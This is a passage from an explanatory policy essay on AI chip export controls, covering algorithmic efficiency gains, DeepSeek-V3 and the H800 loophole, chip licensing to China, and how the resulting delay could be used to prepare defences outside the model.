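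Better algorithms would weaken this protection. Ball estimates that efficiency improves by about 400% a year. If a given result needed a quarter as much computing each year, work that now takes seven years would take about five months two years from now. The draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient methods, which would be much more intrusive than counting chips. Ball opposes trying to fully control AI development, arguing that the ability to build AI spreads too quickly to small groups that governments can't easily observe. He would focus on the few leading companies.

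Ansari raises a more practical objection, that the devices that would make a treaty easiest to verify, such as meters built into chips, are also the least developed. By the time they are ready, advanced chipmaking may be spread across more companies, which would make it harder for governments to get everyone to install the devices.

### Do hardware limits work if good models need only permitted chips?

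DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave critics of chip controls their best-known example. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which competed with leading American models. The company reported training it in about two months on 2,048 H800s, Nvidia's version of the H100 for China. Critics argue that if a company can build such a model with chips it was allowed to buy, governments cannot rely on hardware limits to keep powerful AI from a rival.

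The H800 was nearly as good as the H100 for training, and it was legal only because of a gap in BIS's 2022 rule, which BIS later closed. DeepSeek's success with the H800 therefore shows that the government set its first limit badly, not that a company can do without fast chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

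DeepSeek's efficiency was real, however. Based on its published figures, the main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. If a government wants to keep a rival below a fixed level of ability, the computation needed to reach that level will keep falling. But American companies can use the same methods, many of which DeepSeek published. A company with ten times as many chips as its competitor can still train a larger model, run more experiments and serve more customers.

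Judging by prices, Chinese companies still want more chips than they can get. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million by November 2026, and that renting abroad and buying permitted cards were both becoming harder. A worldwide memory shortage has also raised prices, so controls don't account for all of the increase.

The US government can also undo its own limits by licensing exports. Lau and colleagues cite licensing records showing that by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 deliveries to China. If all the chips had been H200s, their combined TPP would have equaled that of about 2.1 million RTX 5090s. A few licensing decisions could thus have supplied more computing power than smugglers could plausibly move in gaming cards.

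### Using the delay to prepare

If ordinary devices will eventually run today's leading models, controls can at best postpone that. Ball argues that watching the leading developers shows governments what many more people, including criminals, will soon be able to do. The time before those capabilities spread is useful only if someone uses it to prepare.

If a new model could find security flaws in widely used software, its developer could give software companies early access so that they could fix the flaws before a model with the same skill ran on a gaming PC. If the risk were biological, companies that make DNA to order could improve their checks on customers and sequences. Banks could stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity before convincing imitations became cheap. Ball also lists government tests for national security risks before a model's release, which would help officials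 decide which of these defenses were urgent.

These defences have to work outside the model. A company that runs its own model can watch for criminal requests and refuse them. But Ball points out that developers of open models often can't monitor how people use them, and that users can remove built-in safeguards with little computing power.

Export controls do not create most of the delay. It comes from the limited memory of consumer devices and the time that developers take to build smaller models. Controls could lengthen it, though, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open models and would take longer to build them with fewer chips. Ball estimates that an AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a developer with a given fraction of the computing power it needs has to wait:

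delay in years = log₁₀ (computing power needed ÷ computing power available)

A developer with a third of the computing power it needs would wait about six months, and one with a tenth would wait a year. Governments would have to cut its supply to a hundredth to gain a second year. These estimates are rough because part of the fall in cost comes from better chips, which a developer under export controls may be unable to buy. If algorithms alone improved, at a rate of fourfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the computing power would wait about 20 months.

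Either delay may be too short to put some defences in place. A software company can patch phones within days, but hospitals and factories often run old equipment for years without updates. Governments are slow too, and BIS took three years after its October 2023 ban to issue an explicit rule on rented chips.

Well-funded criminals could rent a server or two and run the best open models as soon as developers published them, without waiting for consumer hardware to become powerful enough. One or two servers have far too little computing power to reach the threshold in the November rule.
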